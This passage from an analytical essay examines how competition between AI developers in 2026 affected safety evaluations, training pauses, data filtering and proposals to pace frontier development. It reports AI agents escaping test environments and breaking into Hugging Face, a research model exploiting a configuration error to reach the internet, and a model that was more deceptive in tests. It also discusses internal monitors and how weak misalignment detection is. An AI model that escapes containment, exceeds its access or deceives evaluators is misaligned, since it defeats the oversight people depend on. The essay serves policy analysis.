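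Outsiders can't settle who is right without seeing what the researchers told METR. Rivalry could be involved on either account, since a company in a close race has more secrets to protect and so has reason to enforce its rules strictly. But about five weeks later OpenAI gave outsiders more access, announcing in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November) that METR and three other organisations would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. That is hard to reconcile with a general wish to keep METR out, and fits better with a wish to control what METR learns and from whom.

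Some staff have left over the race. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon's warning about the danger. He thought the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Both men had inside knowledge of the company, but neither named a test that it had skipped.

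### What outside reviewers found

Outside reviews are more systematic than leaks and resignations. METR studies the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough, and can see material that the public can't. For METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions.

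In October 2026 METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from pursuing the wrong goals. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training would prevent it. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

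This is worrying because the protection that comes from limited capability shrinks with every new model. It is weaker evidence about the effects of competition, since nobody yet knows how to prove that a very capable model has the right goals, and a company with no rivals might have written an equally inadequate report. Competition matters more to what a company does next, because a company without rivals could wait for better methods and lose little.

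METR's next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the effect of competition more directly. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and explained that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose the cuts, but other experts can't check those conclusions without most of the best evidence. If Anthropic's explanation is true, rivalry reduced outside scrutiny even though the company was cooperating with its reviewers. The cuts may also have been good for safety, because publishing ways to speed up AI research would speed up the race.

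For the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, independent experts graded eight developers on 35 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI got C+ and Google DeepMind got C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba all got grades in the D range. No company got higher than a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people.

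The companies competing most closely for first place got the best grades, and those further behind got worse ones. This fits the race models in which the laggard takes less care than the leader. The grades may also reflect money, because a large company can afford more safety staff. The index also gives companies credit for publishing policies, which doesn't show that they follow them. The institute is not a neutral judge either, because its president has criticized OpenAI.

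### OpenAI's pauses and Moonshot's filter

A leading AI company can stop training despite competition, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. In July, some of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that another model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It slowed work on Astra as its policy required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

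OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned run on hold. Detectors now inspect the activity inside a model as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

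OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. In a race, this might set a company back by the time that efficiency gains take to offset the extra computing power. At the yearly gains Barnett cites, that is roughly 61 days if efficiency improves 3-fold a year, or 16 days if it improves 60-fold. Both figures are upper limits, because they assume that the company monitors everything it runs.

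The slowdown was brief. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model was Critical and described the stronger safeguards it needed. OpenAI released the model two days later. But the company paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after its monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During that pause OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was also more deceptive in tests.

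OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, acknowledges that asking for stronger evidence of safety slows the company's releases. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that models and their safeguards must now pass a review before moving from research to employee use, and another before public release. By then OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks after announcing a delay.

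Holding back a finished model is the opposite of racing, and OpenAI did it while Anthropic was ahead. There are several other possible explanations:

- **Computing power.** OpenAI was short of it in September and had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A company in that position loses less by pausing training, because it can use the chips to serve customers.
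- **Liability.** In November California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from test environments. The suit came after the pauses, but the company's lawyers could have seen it coming.
- **Reputation.** OpenAI announced the GPT-6.1 delay the day before AI executives met President Trump at the White House.
- **Law.** In May OpenAI had published a separate framework to show how it meets California's and the European Union's new rules. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it.

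None of these explanations rules out a sincere concern about safety, and the break-in gave OpenAI good reason for one. The shortage of computing power explains a pause in training better than it explains holding back a finished model, since the company had already paid to train it. The most likely single cause is the Hugging Face incident, which made the danger concrete and made a second failure much more damaging legally and politically. If so, the case shows that a visible accident can outweigh competition for a few months, but it doesn't show what OpenAI would have done without one.

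Moonshot, a Chinese company about three months behind the American leaders, had less obvious reasons to be careful. It still removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement.

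The method suits an open-weight model because anyone who downloads the parameters can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, but teaching it skills it never learned takes more work. However, a model that scores 81 per cent is still good at hacking. Moonshot may also have had commercial and political motives. US agencies had accused it of industrial-scale distillation six weeks earlier, and a model with weaker hacking skills gives foreign governments one less reason to ban it. The company also gave up little that most customers would pay for, so the filter is weaker evidence of caution than one that made the model worse at ordinary programming.

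### Proposals to slow down together

By September 2026 the heads of the leading companies were asking for a collective slowdown. Amodei (2026) argued for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier* because AI was beginning to speed up the development of its successors, and because a more capable group of agents that behaved as OpenAI's had at Hugging Face could cause a catastrophe. He thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that an extra year or two, used well, could now greatly reduce the danger.

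His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators work inside each company with access like that of employees. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. The second needs help from governments, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. (Competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to supply less.)

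Competition matters most when a safety measure would slow a company down. Anthropic could promise by itself to let evaluators in, because doing so doesn't put it behind. It would lose ground by slowing down, so it wants its rivals to be bound as well. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law covering both evaluator access and the pace of development, including speed limits on AI that improves itself, and listed some first steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. He also described a "race to the top", in which a careful company attracts staff and customers and its competitors copy its practices. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

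Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman also supported pacing AI development and accepted that it would have a downside. He and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. No developer would cross a limit until it had shown its safeguards were good enough. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not specify the first limit or the evidence a company would need to pass it.

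Developers who call for a slowdown may be acting out of self-interest. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for one. A limit that binds everyone could preserve the leader's position. Curi and colleagues quote a post by Alex Bores, the New York legislator, saying that technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. Brockman was a major donor to the campaign network that wants light regulation. But self-interest explains Altman's support for a slowdown less well, because OpenAI was behind Anthropic and a freeze would have kept it there.

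A slowdown among American companies would also give their rivals time to catch up. Suppose the leaders are three months ahead and slow to half speed while a rival continues at full speed. The rival catches them after six months. By then the leaders have made three months' progress, so they have gained three months for safety work. If they slow to quarter speed, the rival catches them after four months, and they again gain three months. However much they slow down, the time they gain before losing first place equals their initial lead. That is much less than Amodei's year or two, which helps explain why he wants to keep the export controls on chips and to negotiate with China as well. The calculation is a little pessimistic, since a rival that learns by distilling the leaders' models would slow down when the leaders did.

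### What a limit would measure

Companies that agree to slow down need a way to tell whether everyone is doing so. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing common limits partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but he described three drawbacks. Loss doesn't capture anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. A company can change the number by adjusting its training or how it measures loss. And a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

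oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives the figures for several older OpenAI models. The last column is an index of general capability that Anthropic uses.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed not to train models below a loss of 0.89, they would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast loss falls at different companies but not the loss values themselves. Kaplan would combine several measures, such as general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

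Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. This makes an agreement harder to enforce by watching large data centres. If an H100 chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40 per cent of that capacity, Huawei's site at Horinger, with the equivalent of 81,000 such chips, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks, and a cluster of 10,000 chips could do it in less than ten months. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it may not cover some of the best models on the market.

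backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, draws a gloomy conclusion from Kaplan's figure for plans that rely on inspectors counting chips. A reply there by Vladimir Nesov cautions that "most" Claude models may not include the strongest ones, such as Fable and Mythos. Knowing how to train a model efficiently is also a scarce resource, and a company with 10,000 chips and worse methods would get a worse model from the same number of operations.

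Limiting research might work better than limiting the size of training runs. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, but calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for the research that produces them. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job their chips do and let auditors check what share of computing power goes into making models more capable. In their example, an agreement reduces this share from 66 to 20 per cent, while 51 per cent serves customers. This closely resembles the common rule in Gan's model, which cut the risk of catastrophe sharply. Dean and Larsen think a basic version of the audit would be too easy to cheat, but that extra checks could reduce the error to about 6 per cent.

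Such an audit needs companies to open their records to outsiders, and they have started to do this to a small extent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its computing power. But Anthropic disclosed this voluntarily and chose what to measure. METR's experience with redactions suggests that the most useful records may also be the ones companies least want rivals to see.

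### Close rivals and distant ones

Most of the pressure in this record comes from competitors with nearly equal capabilities. Coxon complained about a race between OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies in the same city that can both build frontier models. The competitor clauses concern other frontier developers, and Anthropic withheld evidence from METR's readers so that other developers couldn't use it. More equal access to the means of building frontier models would not relieve any of this pressure and might add more competitors.

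The delay of 16 to 61 days from OpenAI's monitoring is shorter than the leading American companies' three-month lead over Moonshot's Kimi, so they could accept that delay and stay ahead of Moonshot. But the delay could easily be longer than one American company's lead over another. As in the 2013 race model, a smaller lead leaves less room for precautions, although the companies' real leads over each other are uncertain and change with every release.

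Unequal access between countries affects developers mainly through governments. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and added that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter. His reasoning depends on the fear of becoming the side without the best AI, as the four-link argument predicts. But the US was ahead at the time, and Bessent was arguing against a slowdown, not for skipping tests. Developers also use this argument. Amodei opposes a complete stop partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

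There is much less evidence about developers far behind the frontier. Their low grades in the safety index suggest that they take fewer precautions, while Moonshot's filter shows that at least one of them will give up some capability. Both pieces of evidence come mostly from what the companies chose to publish. No Chinese developer has let an outside group examine its work as closely as METR has examined Anthropic's, so it is still unknown whether chip shortages have made these companies less careful.
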